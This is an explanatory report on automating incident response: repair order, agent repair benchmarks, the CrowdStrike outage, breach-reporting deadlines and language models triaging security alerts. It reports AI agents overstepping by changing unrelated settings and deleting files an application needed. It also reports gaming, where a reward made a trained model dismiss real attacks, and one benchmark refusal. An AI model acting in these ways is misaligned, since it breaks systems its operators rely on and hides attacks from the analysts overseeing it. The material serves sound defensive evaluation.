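Organisations are slow to patch. According to CyberScoop, Verizon found that the median time to fully patch a vulnerability rose from 32 days to 43. The 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those under active attack, down from 38% a year earlier. IT Brew reports that the median organisation had 16 listed vulnerabilities to patch in 2025, up from 11.

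Much of the 43 days presumably goes to finding every affected machine, testing the patch and arranging restarts, since a playbook can probably update one laptop in minutes. Automation can shorten some of this work, but a company that skips the testing risks installing a faulty patch.

### Evidence that a repair destroys

A computer's memory holds information that may not be on its disk, including running programs, open connections and sometimes encryption keys. Some malicious programs exist only in memory. Many patches require a restart, which erases nearly all of this. If the playbook patches the accountant's laptop first, the team may never find out what the hidden program was doing.

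The playbook should copy the memory before the disk and store both copies off the device. A standard package of logs and system data may not include the memory, so the evidence step could report success without saving it, and the next step would then erase it.

This order can do too much damage if ransomware is still encrypting the laptop's files, because it encrypts more of them while the playbook copies memory. Switching the laptop off would stop the encryption but could also erase a key that would have unlocked the files. Whoever writes a fixed playbook has to choose in advance, without knowing which files are on the laptop.

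### A defensible order

The superseded 2012 edition of NIST's incident guide, as summarised in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61*, tells responders to remove malicious software, disable breached accounts and deal with the exploited vulnerabilities. They then restore the systems, confirm that they work normally, and consider monitoring them more closely for a while. This is still a sensible basis for repairing one device. With evidence capture added, the order would be:

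1. Isolate the device and revoke the user's sessions, so that the attacker can't interfere with the repair or spread further.
2. Copy the memory and then the disk.
3. Remove the attacker's programs, or wipe the device and rebuild it.
4. Install the patch. Patching earlier is wasted work if the team then wipes the device, and a malicious program could interfere with the installation. On a device that has to stay connected, the patch may need to come first, because the attacker could otherwise return through the same hole.
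5. Issue new credentials, after the hidden program is gone, so that it can't copy them too.
6. Test the device.
7. Release it and keep watching it.

### Patching, cleaning and rebuilding

| Repair | Can the team reverse it? | What success shows | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Usually, by uninstalling the patch | One known hole is closed | The attacker's programs and stolen passwords |
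| Cleaning | Partly, if the tool keeps what it removes | The items the tool found are gone | Anything the tool missed |
| Rebuilding | Only with a copy of the old disk | The old system and its programs are gone | Stolen passwords, malware in firmware or restored files, and the original hole if the new system has it too |

Cleaning is the hardest of these to trust, because it works only if someone finds everything. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 23 language models could do this. They attacked ten cloud servers and gave each model a frozen copy of the disk, along with a security product's alerts and scan results. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could trigger an alert. Each model had to report what had happened and write a repair plan.

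Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 79.0% of the available points for finding problems and 65.7% for planning repairs. It refused one of the ten cases, so its averages cover the other nine. No model found and planned to fix everything on any server. The plans usually started well, for example by stopping a malicious program and deleting its file, but they often left out replacing leaked passwords or checking that the server's normal services still ran.

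The models had particular trouble with persistence, the changes an attacker makes to keep access after a restart or clean-up, such as adding a scheduled task or an extra account. The best score for planning its removal was 49.4%. A conventional disk scanner earned only 2.1% of the points for finding persistence, so a clean scan is very weak evidence that an attacker can't return.

When Wang and colleagues gave the models general routines from an incident response team, Claude Opus 4.7's score for planning the removal of persistence rose from 49% to 75%. The same instructions lowered GLM-5.1's detection score by 12 points on one server, perhaps because the model stopped looking once it had covered the listed categories. Three of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.7, graded all the plans. On a sample, their marks agreed closely with a human expert's, and none noticeably favoured its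 own model family. Nobody ran the plans, so the scores don't show how many would have broken a server.

Rebuilding avoids most of this search, because a playbook can wipe a laptop and install a known clean system without identifying every change the attacker made. Rebuilding is the most destructive repair, but it is probably also the easiest to automate well for an office laptop whose files are stored elsewhere.

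Wiping a device also makes choosing the wrong one much more harmful. If the playbook in the earlier example had wiped the recruiter's laptop instead of only isolating it, the recruiter would also have lost any files stored only on it. A server is even harder to rebuild, because the team has to restore its data and settings, and a recent backup may contain the attacker's changes.

### How often agents break what they repair

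Few experiments have tested whether agents can repair live machines and keep them working. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes the most useful one, a set of 23 contests on the training platform Hack The Box. In each contest, two teams of agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4, received identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had 15 minutes to defend its own machine and attack the other's, which gave 46 attempts at defence in total.

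The defending agent patched at least one vulnerability in 25 attempts (54.3%). In 11 of those (23.9% of all attempts), it kept the services fully available throughout, and in 7 of those 11 (15.2% of all attempts), the other team also never got in. The other 14 patched machines lost some service.

The patches may not have caused the service failures. Agents often changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote login, and service also dropped on several machines where the agent had found no vulnerability. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the work wasn't fully unattended. Newer models might do better. The gap between 54.3% and 23.9% shows how much the result depends on whether a broken service counts as a failure.

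In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got much better results on a narrower task. One agent attacked a pharmacy management application with ten known vulnerabilities, and another repaired the code using the attacker's reports. After five rounds, the defender had fixed 90% of the vulnerabilities without disrupting the service. When the agents cooperated instead, the disruption rate reached 60%. Some of those repairs stopped the attack only by breaking the application, such as by deleting files it needed. Huang and colleagues credit the attacker's precise reports for the difference. This is plausible, but they tested only ten vulnerabilities in one application.

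Agents can also correct unsafe settings. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three Linux virtual machines, where a security scanner had found about 25, 80 and 250 problems. One agent proposed each fix, two others had to approve it, and the scanner then checked the result. The best run corrected 73% of the problems. A fixed filter excluded changes to disk partitions and file systems, because a mistake there could lose data or stop the machine from starting. The machines had no intruder on them, and passing the scan doesn't show that every application still works.

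Agents do better at writing patches for source code. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, reports success rates of 80% to 84% for three recent models on a benchmark of real vulnerabilities. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found that only 24.8% of the patches in its test were fully correct, though the two tests aren't directly comparable. Most patches in the second test preserved nearly all of the program's functions, but many left the vulnerability open. A check that only tests whether the program still runs would pass many of those faulty patches.

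Repairing the accountant's laptop also wouldn't normally require writing a patch, because the playbook would install one that the manufacturer has already written and tested. The main problems are choosing the right patch, removing the attacker and keeping her other software working.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

Even a manufacturer's own update can break working computers. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its endpoint software, and Windows computers around the world began to crash. This was a routine update, not an incident response or a vulnerability patch, but it shows what can happen when software changes a whole fleet of machines at once.

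CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for one type of rule, which listed 21 inputs, and the software on each computer, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. When a new rule required a specific value there, the software read past the end of the list in memory. Because it was running in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

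CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule and already released several without trouble. Its automatic checker examined the new rules, but it was also built on the assumption that the software would supply 21 inputs. An automated repair can fail in the same way if the repair and its final check rely on the same wrong assumption.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) lists the faulty file's timestamp as 04:09 UTC and the corrected file's as 05:27 UTC. In those 78 minutes, the update disabled "millions of Windows devices", according to The Hacker News (2024).

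Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't received it, but many of the others couldn't recover by themselves. CrowdStrike's software loads early when Windows starts, so a computer could crash again before downloading the corrected file. The manual fix was to open the Windows recovery environment and delete the faulty file (Reveald, 2024). This usually takes someone at the machine, because ordinary remote management tools need a running system.

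CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows installations online was more than 97% of the pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers that had recovered was probably lower.

CrowdStrike corrected the miscount, added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list, and began testing every input with specific values. New detection rules now go to a small group of machines first and then to progressively larger groups, with a waiting period at each stage, and customers can choose when and where to accept them. The company had already released its endpoint software in stages, starting with its own computers (CrowdStrike, 2024).

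### What staging can and can't catch

Staged rollout works very well against a fault that affects every machine. If a company with 10,000 laptops patches 50 first and none of them restarts, it has lost 50 laptops instead of 10,000.

Testing a patch on a small group first works less well against rare faults. If a patch breaks one laptop in 500, the chance that at least one of the first 50 fails is only about 10% (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). The company would need to try the patch on about 1,500 laptops for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. The first group also has to include the same mix of hardware and software as the rest, since a fault may affect only one model or one accounting program.

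A playbook that patches only the accountant's laptop risks one machine, which is already out of use. If it then finds the same vulnerability on 3,000 other laptops, it should patch them in stages because it is changing the whole fleet. The laptops patched last stay exposed for longer, so the team may need to block the attack another way in the meantime.

### The tests before release

A working attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but a repair doesn't prove itself in the same way. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for security agents, describes defensive success as "not self-certifying". The playbook therefore needs separate tests, preferably from something other than the agent that made the repair. Before release, a device should pass at least these:

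- **Identity:** The device's own records show the attack behind the alert.
- **Removal:** After a restart, a search of running programs, start-up settings, scheduled tasks and accounts finds nothing unexplained. The restart matters because it triggers many of the attacker's persistence methods.
- **Vulnerability:** If the attacker used one, a scan finds the corrected version, and the original attack fails on a test copy.
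- **Credentials:** The old password and sessions no longer work, and the account has no unfamiliar sign-in device or mail-forwarding rule.
- **Function:** The user's main applications work, or the server answers realistic requests correctly.
- **Protection:** The endpoint software is reporting normally and responds to a harmless command.

The playbook in the accountant's example uses a weaker test, releasing her laptop if the SIEM shows no connections to the attacker's server since isolation. But isolation blocks those connections when it works, so the laptop could pass with the hidden program still running. The playbook should also check for blocked connection attempts, which the endpoint software may record.

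Even that can fail if the test is too short. A program that contacts its server every four hours, and last did so at 10:02, won't try again until 14:02, three hours after the example's release time. Boboila and colleagues similarly point out that an attack can start and finish between two periodic checks without leaving a visible trace. The team could keep the accountant's laptop under observation while she works from a spare, or release it with closer monitoring for the next few days.

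A rebuilt laptop can probably go through all of these tests without a person, because the playbook can compare it with a known clean system. A cleaned server is much harder to test, since there may be no full record of its state before the attack. If a cleaned device fails the removal test, rebuilding it is usually safer than cleaning it again.

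## Who must be told, and what can a machine tell them?

When software isolates a device, four groups may need to know: the person using it, the staff who run any service that depends on it, the security team, and regulators or any customers whose data the attacker may have reached. A playbook can message all of them within a minute, but confirming that anyone has read the messages is much harder. A report to a regulator also depends on legal judgements, and the playbook usually lacks the facts needed to make them.

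### The person whose laptop stops working

The playbook isolates the accountant's laptop at 10:05 and then has to notify her some other way. Even if selective isolation leaves her mail working, an attacker who controls the mailbox can delete the message before she sees it. A call or text to her phone is safer, if the number comes from personnel records rather than an account profile the attacker could have edited.

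The message should tell the accountant that the company disconnected her laptop on purpose, that she should leave it switched on and not connect it to a hotspot, and how to finish the payment run without it. It shouldn't include a link or a telephone number, because fraudsters send texts that look just like this. It can instead tell her to ring the help desk on the number printed on her staff card. The help desk then has to check who is calling, since an attacker could pose as her and ask for the laptop to be reconnected.

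A "sent" status shows only that the messaging service accepted the text. A reply containing a word from the message, or a key pressed during the call, is better evidence that the recipient got it. The playbook should accept only these as confirmation, or an out-of-office reply could count. If the recipient hasn't answered after ten minutes, the playbook can contact their manager or send someone to their desk.

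### The staff who run the service

If the isolated device is a server, the engineers on call for the service need to be told first. Otherwise they may treat the outage as an ordinary fault and restart the server, losing the evidence in its memory. The message should name the service in words they use ("payroll", not "SRV-0417"). It should also list what still works, when the isolation expires and who can lift it.

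Paging systems handle unread messages fairly well, because they ring one engineer and then ring the next if the first doesn't acknowledge the page. But an acknowledgement at three in the morning may only mean that someone silenced a phone. For an important service, the playbook should require a more specific reply, such as confirmation that the backup is running. The last person on the call list should be a manager with the authority to choose between the outage and the risk of leaving the device connected.

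### The security team

The security team needs a message with the evidence, the verdict, the result of every command and a list of what remains unknown. The message should also link to the original records, because a summary can be wrong. The playbook should assign it to a named analyst, since no one in particular is responsible for reading a post in a shared channel. If the analyst hasn't accepted it within a set time, the playbook should pass it to the shift leader.

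Notification can also fail if staff get so many messages that they stop reading them. In the earlier example, the software isolates about 29 devices a day, 20 of them by mistake. If each isolation produces a message to the user, the help desk, the service's staff and the security team, that makes about 116 messages a day, 80 of them about devices isolated by mistake. The playbook should interrupt people only when they have something to do, and put everything else in a daily list. If a faulty detection rule causes 1,900 isolations, one message should cover them all.

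### Regulators, customers and the reporting clocks

Four sets of rules cover many of the larger organisations in the European Union and the United States, and each counts its reporting deadline from a different point. The two EU sets are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's data protection law, and NIS2, its directive on cybersecurity in important sectors. The two US sets are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules for listed companies and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 law.

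| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours, where feasible | In force, with changes under discussion |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month after the notification | In force through national laws |
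| SEC, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company's decision that an incident is material | Four business days | In force, though industry groups want it repealed |
| CIRCIA | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a payment | Not yet in force |

JD Supra's *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines* notes that the GDPR also requires notification "without undue delay", so 72 hours is an outer limit, and a company that can notify sooner must do so. It can send the details in phases. If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, the company must also tell them, in plain language, what happened, what the consequences may be and whom to contact. An email that bounces does not notify anyone. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the law requires a public announcement or something equally effective.

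The EU may soon relax these rules. Companies must now report a breach unless it is unlikely to pose a risk to individuals, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk, and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, kept both changes in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), so the current threshold and 72-hour deadline still apply.

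The Commission wanted one EU-wide portal for reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and several other laws, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*. The Council instead prefers a portal in each member state, with an EU-level information point, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026) reports that since 11 September 2026, companies that make connected products have also had to send an early warning within 24 hours when attackers exploit a vulnerability in a product or a severe incident affects its security.

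The American rules are also unsettled. freewritings.law (2026) reports that five trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to rescind or significantly narrow its incident disclosure requirement. The SEC doesn't appear to have proposed either change since, and FGS Global's *As SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules change* says the range of possible outcomes is wide. CISA sent its final CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still open on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

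A playbook can draft much of each of these reports. For example, CISA's new voluntary form includes questions about malware and the attacker's techniques, and the ticket may already contain the answers. The playbook should also store the reference number that comes back, so that staff can tell if a report failed to upload over a weekend.

### When did the organisation become aware?

Suppose the attack on the accountant's laptop happens early on a Saturday. The software reaches its verdict at 02:04 and closes the ticket at 03:05, and an analyst first reads the ticket at 09:00 on Monday. If the company became aware at the verdict, its GDPR deadline is 02:04 on Tuesday, 17 hours after the analyst reads the ticket, and any early warning under NIS2 was due on Sunday, before anyone had read it. If the company became aware only when the analyst read the ticket, the GDPR deadline is 09:00 on Thursday.

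The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, defines awareness in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). An organisation is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has occurred and has compromised personal data. A verdict of "malicious" may not establish either part. If only 31% of isolations are correct, as in the earlier example, the verdict is far from certain, and it doesn't show whether the attacker reached any personal data. The evidence collected a few minutes later could show both, for instance if it records the hidden program copying the payroll file, which makes that moment a better candidate than the verdict for when the organisation became aware.

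The EDPB allows a short investigation before an organisation counts as "aware" of a breach, but sets no general time limit for it. In its example of a bank statement sent to the wrong customer, the investigation takes less than 24 hours. Tavares, in *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, a private submission to the board, asked how long "short" is and called "aware" a bit vague. A generous reading doesn't help the company much, since nobody was investigating during the 55 hours before Monday morning. The board also expects organisations to have measures that establish immediately whether a breach has taken place. The company can't wait for a full risk assessment either, as Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines* warns.

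The closest precedent is probably the €450,000 fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on Twitter in December 2020 for failing to notify and document a breach promptly (CookieLawInfo, 2021). Twitter's Dublin company was responsible for the data, and its American parent handled the incident. The Dublin company learned of the breach on 7 January 2019, after staff at the parent had failed to follow the internal procedure for telling it. The regulator decided that the Dublin company should have been aware by 3 January at the latest. An organisation therefore can't rely on a failure in its own process to delay the start of the notification period.

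People knew about the breach in that case, though, and no regulator or court appears to have ruled on one that only software had detected. A regulator would probably ask when a reasonable process would have alerted a person. A company that chose to let software close tickets over the weekend would struggle to argue that it became aware only at 09:00 on Monday. But if every automated verdict counted as awareness, companies would have to treat thousands of false alarms as known breaches, which can't be the intention.

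American reporting deadlines raise the same problem. The SEC's four days start when the company decides that an incident is material, and closing a ticket probably does not count as that decision. But the company must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, and it is unclear whether detection by software counts as discovery. In its 2024 draft rule for CIRCIA, CISA expected a preliminary analysis to take hours, not days, and expected specialists rather than executives to form the "reasonable belief". The draft does not address what happens when software does the specialists' work.

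Until someone settles this, it is safer under the GDPR and NIS2 to count the deadline from when the company's own records first support the conclusion, and to have the playbook phone whoever handles reporting then. Reporting too early carries little risk under the GDPR, because the EDPB doesn't expect penalties for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. An SEC filing is public and can move the share price, so a company shouldn't file one as a precaution.

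### Judgements the law leaves to the organisation

All four rules depend on how serious the incident is, and the organisation has to judge that itself:

- **Risk to individuals (GDPR):** Four hundred stolen payroll records may pose little risk if the file was encrypted and the key is safe. The risk is much higher if the attacker can read bank details.
- **Significance (NIS2):** An incident counts if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.
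- **Materiality (SEC):** The test is whether a reasonable investor would probably consider the incident important. That can depend on lost customers or a pending merger, which don't appear in a security log.
- **Substantial harm (draft CIRCIA rule):** National Law Review lists serious loss of data or service, effects on safety, disruption of operations and compromise through a third party.

Software can count the records in the payroll file and check whether it was encrypted. It could draft an assessment, but someone who knows the business has to judge the risk. The EU's proposed high-risk threshold would make this judgement more important, since regulators would see fewer borderline cases. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* recommends involving lawyers in these assessments, partly to keep them legally privileged. If an agent writes "customer data stolen" in a ticket at 02:20,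 a court might later treat the entry as an ordinary, unprivileged company record.

An automated response can also create a reportable incident. NIS2 covers events that make a service unavailable, even if no one attacked it. If security software wrongly isolates a hospital's records server and severely disrupts care, the hospital may have to report the incident.

### The record of an unattended run

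The GDPR requires organisations to document every personal data breach, including those they don't report, so that a regulator can check their decisions. Twitter's fine was partly for failing to do this. The draft CIRCIA rule would require organisations to keep records of reported incidents for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). Neither rule was written with unattended playbooks in mind, but a useful record of the Saturday run might look like this:

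```
authority     playbook version 12; approver: head of security
              permitted targets: staff laptops
trigger       firewall alert, 02:02:10 UTC, original stored
find_device   question: which device held 10.20.4.31 at 02:02:10 UTC?
              answer: FIN-LT-014; address log entry stored
judge         verdict: malicious
              model version, instructions, inputs and output stored
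isolate       sent 02:05:01, accepted 02:05:02, traffic stopped 02:05:09
notify        owner called 02:06, no answer; manager confirmed 02:16
changes       files removed, patches installed, accounts altered
closure       03:05, by playbook; no person had reviewed the run
reporting     undecided; assigned to the privacy officer
```

The record should include the playbook's queries as well as their results. In the earlier case of the recruiter's laptop, the result looked valid, but the query contained the wrong time. The record should also include copies of the original log entries, because a SIEM may delete them after a few months. If a language model gave the verdict, the team needs its exact inputs and output, since running the model again may produce a different verdict. The model's explanation is worth keeping too, but it may not describe what led to the verdict.

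The playbook should write this record to a store that neither the attacker nor the agent can alter. Access to the store should also be limited, because copies of a laptop's memory can contain passwords and private messages.

### Who answers for the decision

The organisation remains responsible when software makes the decision. Michalsons' *EDPB publishes guidelines on personal data breach notifications* notes that a regulator may sanction the controller, the organisation that decides how personal data is used, for failing to report a breach. The fine can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A contract may let the organisation recover some of its losses from a software supplier, but it doesn't transfer the duty to report. Under NIS2, management must also approve and oversee the organisation's security measures, and can be held liable for failures.

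Responsibility is easier to lose track of inside the company, where one person may have written the playbook, another approved it, and a supplier may have updated the model since. The "authority" line should therefore name someone who currently accepts responsibility for that version and its permitted targets. If that person leaves, the company should appoint a successor before the playbook runs again.

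## What is missed when nobody reads the ticket before it closes?

The main things missed are real attacks that the software judges harmless. In one recent benchmark, six systems built on the same language model dismissed between about 3% and 70% of the attack alerts they received. How a system gathers evidence seems to matter more than how much it reasons. Much of the data on this comes from simulated or replayed attacks.

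### Closing as benign and closing as resolved

Closing a ticket can mean that nothing was wrong, or that an attack is over. In the accountant's case, the software might return "benign" at 10:04 and close the ticket without isolating her laptop, so the attacker would stay connected. Or it might return "malicious", run the whole sequence on the recruiter's laptop by mistake, and close the ticket as resolved at 11:05. Both are wrongful closures because the attack is still going on.

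The software needs a harmless explanation for the triggering activity to close an alert as benign, but to close an incident as resolved it needs evidence that the attacker has lost every way in, including stolen passwords and other devices. That is usually harder to show because the search has to extend beyond one laptop.

Some systems also treat insufficient evidence as a reason to take no action. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of cooperating agents that sorts alerts needing no action into four categories: suspicious but expected activity, a flawed detection rule, errors in the data, and insufficient evidence. A playbook that closes everything labelled "non-actionable" will also close the alerts with insufficient evidence, some of which may be real attacks.

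The available experiments mostly measure alerts closed as benign. When an incident is wrongly closed as resolved, the cause is often an error in an earlier step, such as a lookup that picked the wrong device.

### Why wrongful closure is hard to notice

When software wrongly closes an alert, nobody complains because everyone's computer keeps working, whereas a user whose laptop is wrongly isolated usually calls the help desk within minutes. People may discover the mistake only when the attacker does visible damage, an outsider reports stolen data or a later alert leads back to the same device. Mandiant reports a median of 14 days before anyone detects an intruder, which gives a rough idea of how long that can take.

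Wrongly closing tickets can also improve the team's performance figures. Suppose a team receives 100 alerts a day, of which two are real. The software closes each false alarm in one minute, and a real attack takes four hours to handle. The average time to close a ticket is then 5.8 minutes. If the software wrongly closes both real alerts in a minute each, the average falls to one minute, and the team appears nearly six times faster despite missing both attacks.

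Accuracy is just as misleading when attacks are rare. In the earlier example of 2,000 alerts with 10 real attacks, software that closes every alert is right 99.5% of the time but misses all 10 attacks. The useful figure is the miss rate, the share of real attacks that the software closes. But a team can only calculate it by finding the missed attacks, and closing tickets without a person removes the review that would find them.

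### What a language model closed in a simulated network

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint from November, follows simulated attacks from the first log entry to the analyst's queue. Canale built an artificial company of 200 people and 343 devices, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. The company produces about 415,000 log events a day. The events include 26 types of attack and plenty of harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

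In the main triage experiment, 73 attacks began during the day and a half that counted towards the results. Ordinary detection software combined weak signals into alerts and raised at least one for 39 of the attacks. A language model then read each alert, up to 25 of the log events behind it and some background about the person or device. If the model labelled an alert benign with at least 70% confidence, the alert closed.

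The model cut false alarms by roughly 90%, from 32.7 a day to about 3. It also left no open alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks (31% to 44%).

| What handled the alerts | Detected attacks erased, out of 39 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| No model, all alerts go to analysts | 0 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model | 17 | 2.7 |
| The small model, with fixed limits on closing | 11 | 7.3 |
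| Gemini 4 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, with rare and severe signals sent straight to analysts | 9 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent that runs its own searches | 9 | 9.3 |

The fixed limits let the small model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 90% and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. They kept 6 of the 17 attacks from being closed, but added 4.6 false alarms a day. Letting Gemini 4 run its own searches kept three attacks from being closed, but let through almost three times as many false alarms.

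Canale found no answer in which a model cited a log event missing from the material. Rerunning the triage stage gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, so asking again wouldn't have caught the mistakes. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18 on the Brier score, which measures how well stated probabilities match outcomes. Perfect predictions score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

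When Canale removed background details such as a person's role, team and usual hours, the share of all 73 attacks that still reached analysts through the small model fell from 30% to 21%. Many alerts are hard to judge without knowing what is normal for the employee, so a company with outdated staff records may get results closer to 21%.

### Why the faster response contained fewer attacks

Canale then tested letting the model's verdict trigger the response. Under one policy, a simulated person reviewed every alert. Under the other, a "malicious" verdict with at least 80% confidence isolated the device or account at once, a "benign" verdict closed the alert, and everything else went to a person.

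| Policy | Attacks contained, out of 73 | Median time to contain | Reviews a day | Wrongful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | Not reported |
| Automatic response | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 2 of 16 a day |

The automatic policy was about three times as fast as human review but contained roughly half as many attacks. Detection limited both policies, since 34 of the 73 attacks never raised an alert. The automatic policy most likely contained fewer of the rest because a wrong "benign" verdict ended the response without anyone opening the alert, whereas under human review someone still opened it about half an hour later.

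Canale lists closed attacks as one of the drawbacks of automation, but doesn't break down by cause the 15 attacks that only the human policy contained. The triage results are consistent with closures explaining some of them, since the models erased 12 to 17 detected attacks in the same simulated run.

The median of 8.9 minutes covers only the attacks that the automatic policy contained. An attack whose ticket the software wrongly closes is left out, however long it continues. Across all 39 detected attacks, the policy would have no finite median, because it contained fewer than half of them.

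Automatic response also saved 70 reviews a day. Over the day and a half, that is about 105 fewer reviews and 15 fewer contained attacks, or seven reviews saved for each additional attack that wasn't contained. If a review takes ten minutes, the company saves a little over an hour of work per missed attack, which is far too little to justify missing it. The ratio would probably be much better at a real company. Canale's company suffers about 49 attacks a day, and if attacks were rarer, the same software would save many more reviews for each one it missed.

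The human policy may also look better than it should. Canale modelled the delay before a person reviews an alert by drawing it from a distribution based on working hours, so the 32 is weak evidence of how accurately a tired analyst would judge the last of 76 alerts.

Requiring 95% confidence before an automatic action reduced the actions to 14 a day, of which an average of 1.3 were wrongful. The threshold reduces the number of devices isolated by mistake, but it does not help detect attacks that the model has classified as benign.

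### Deciding first what the model may close

Canale's recommended design applies a fixed policy before the model. The policy sends rare and severe signals, and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more, straight to analysts. The model handles only the remaining alerts, and it can close one only if its confidence is at least 90%. The design also improves detection by linking evidence about the same person, device or service across different logs.

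Canale tested it on three simulated runs with 209 attacks. The detection software found 127 of them (61%). Of those, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the other 25 depended on it. With Gemini 4, all 25 still reached analysts, and false alarms fell from 17.8 a day to 5.8. The model closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

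This result is much better, but the policy explains only part of the improvement. When Canale removed the limits on closing, Gemini 4 erased four attacks. The improved detection had a far larger effect. On one simulated run, the same model kept 37% of all attacks with the simpler detection and 67% with the improved version, at the same number of false alarms. The design still depends on people, who receive about 124 alerts a day from a company of 200 employees.

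The result was slightly worse on three fresh runs that Canale generated after fixing the design. It kept 57% of the attacks, again with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model erased four. Gemini 4 can also give different answers to the same alert. In a separate test, it closed an alert that it had earlier left open, and that was the attack's only alert.

Unfamiliar attacks were a much bigger problem. The design found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types that Canale had used to tune the detection rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of ten other types. Most of the attacks of those ten types never produced an alert, so the model had little effect on this result. Checking closed tickets would not find the attacks that produced no alert, because they never had a ticket.

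Real data gave the weakest results. Canale's systems found the test attackers only once in sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory while staying within 100 false alarms a day. The logs came from a single source, so the systems had little to link together. Canale describes the simulation as a best case because it records every event needed to connect one system's logs with another's.

### How training can teach a model to close too much

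An organisation might want to train a small model on its own past alerts to keep sensitive logs in-house. Canale did this with a 4-billion-parameter model, leaving ten types of attack out of the training data. After training on labelled examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about those unfamiliar attacks. Canale then added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and the share of wrongful closures rose in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. A second pass through the labelled examples lowered it to 13%.

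The reward may explain the increase. It gave 1 point for closing a false alarm and took away 1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to a person earned 0.5, and sending a false alarm to a person earned nothing. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, then:

```
average reward for closing = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
average reward for review  = 0.5p
closing pays when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, so when p < 0.4
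```

A model that follows this reward should close an alert even if it estimates a 39% chance of an attack. That is far too high for most companies. If a review costs $10 of an analyst's time and would prevent $20,000 of damage from a real attack, closing the alert is cheaper only when the chance of an attack is below 0.05%.

Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger reduced wrongful closures from 57% to 43% in one run, but they rose from 68% to 70% in another. The trained models also reported 90% confidence in every answer, because every training example had used that figure, so a rule that required 90% confidence for closure would never have stopped them.

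### How agents dismiss real attacks

In Canale's main triage test, the software chose the evidence for the model. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder task, in which the model has to find the evidence itself. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, appeared in October. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM and selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

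The agent receives one alert at a time and decides what to search for. It can look up related alerts, follow a user or network address through the logs, count events and look for unusual patterns. It must then either escalate the alert to an analyst or dismiss it. The correct answers stay hidden until scoring.

Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best was also the simplest. It made up to three searches and then decided, and it missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). The worst wrote and answered questions to check its decision before confirming it. It missed 70.2% of the alerts and used more than six times as much text.

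The simplest approach would still look good on a dashboard, because its published scores imply it sent analysts only one false alarm and that about 92% of the alerts it dismissed were harmless.

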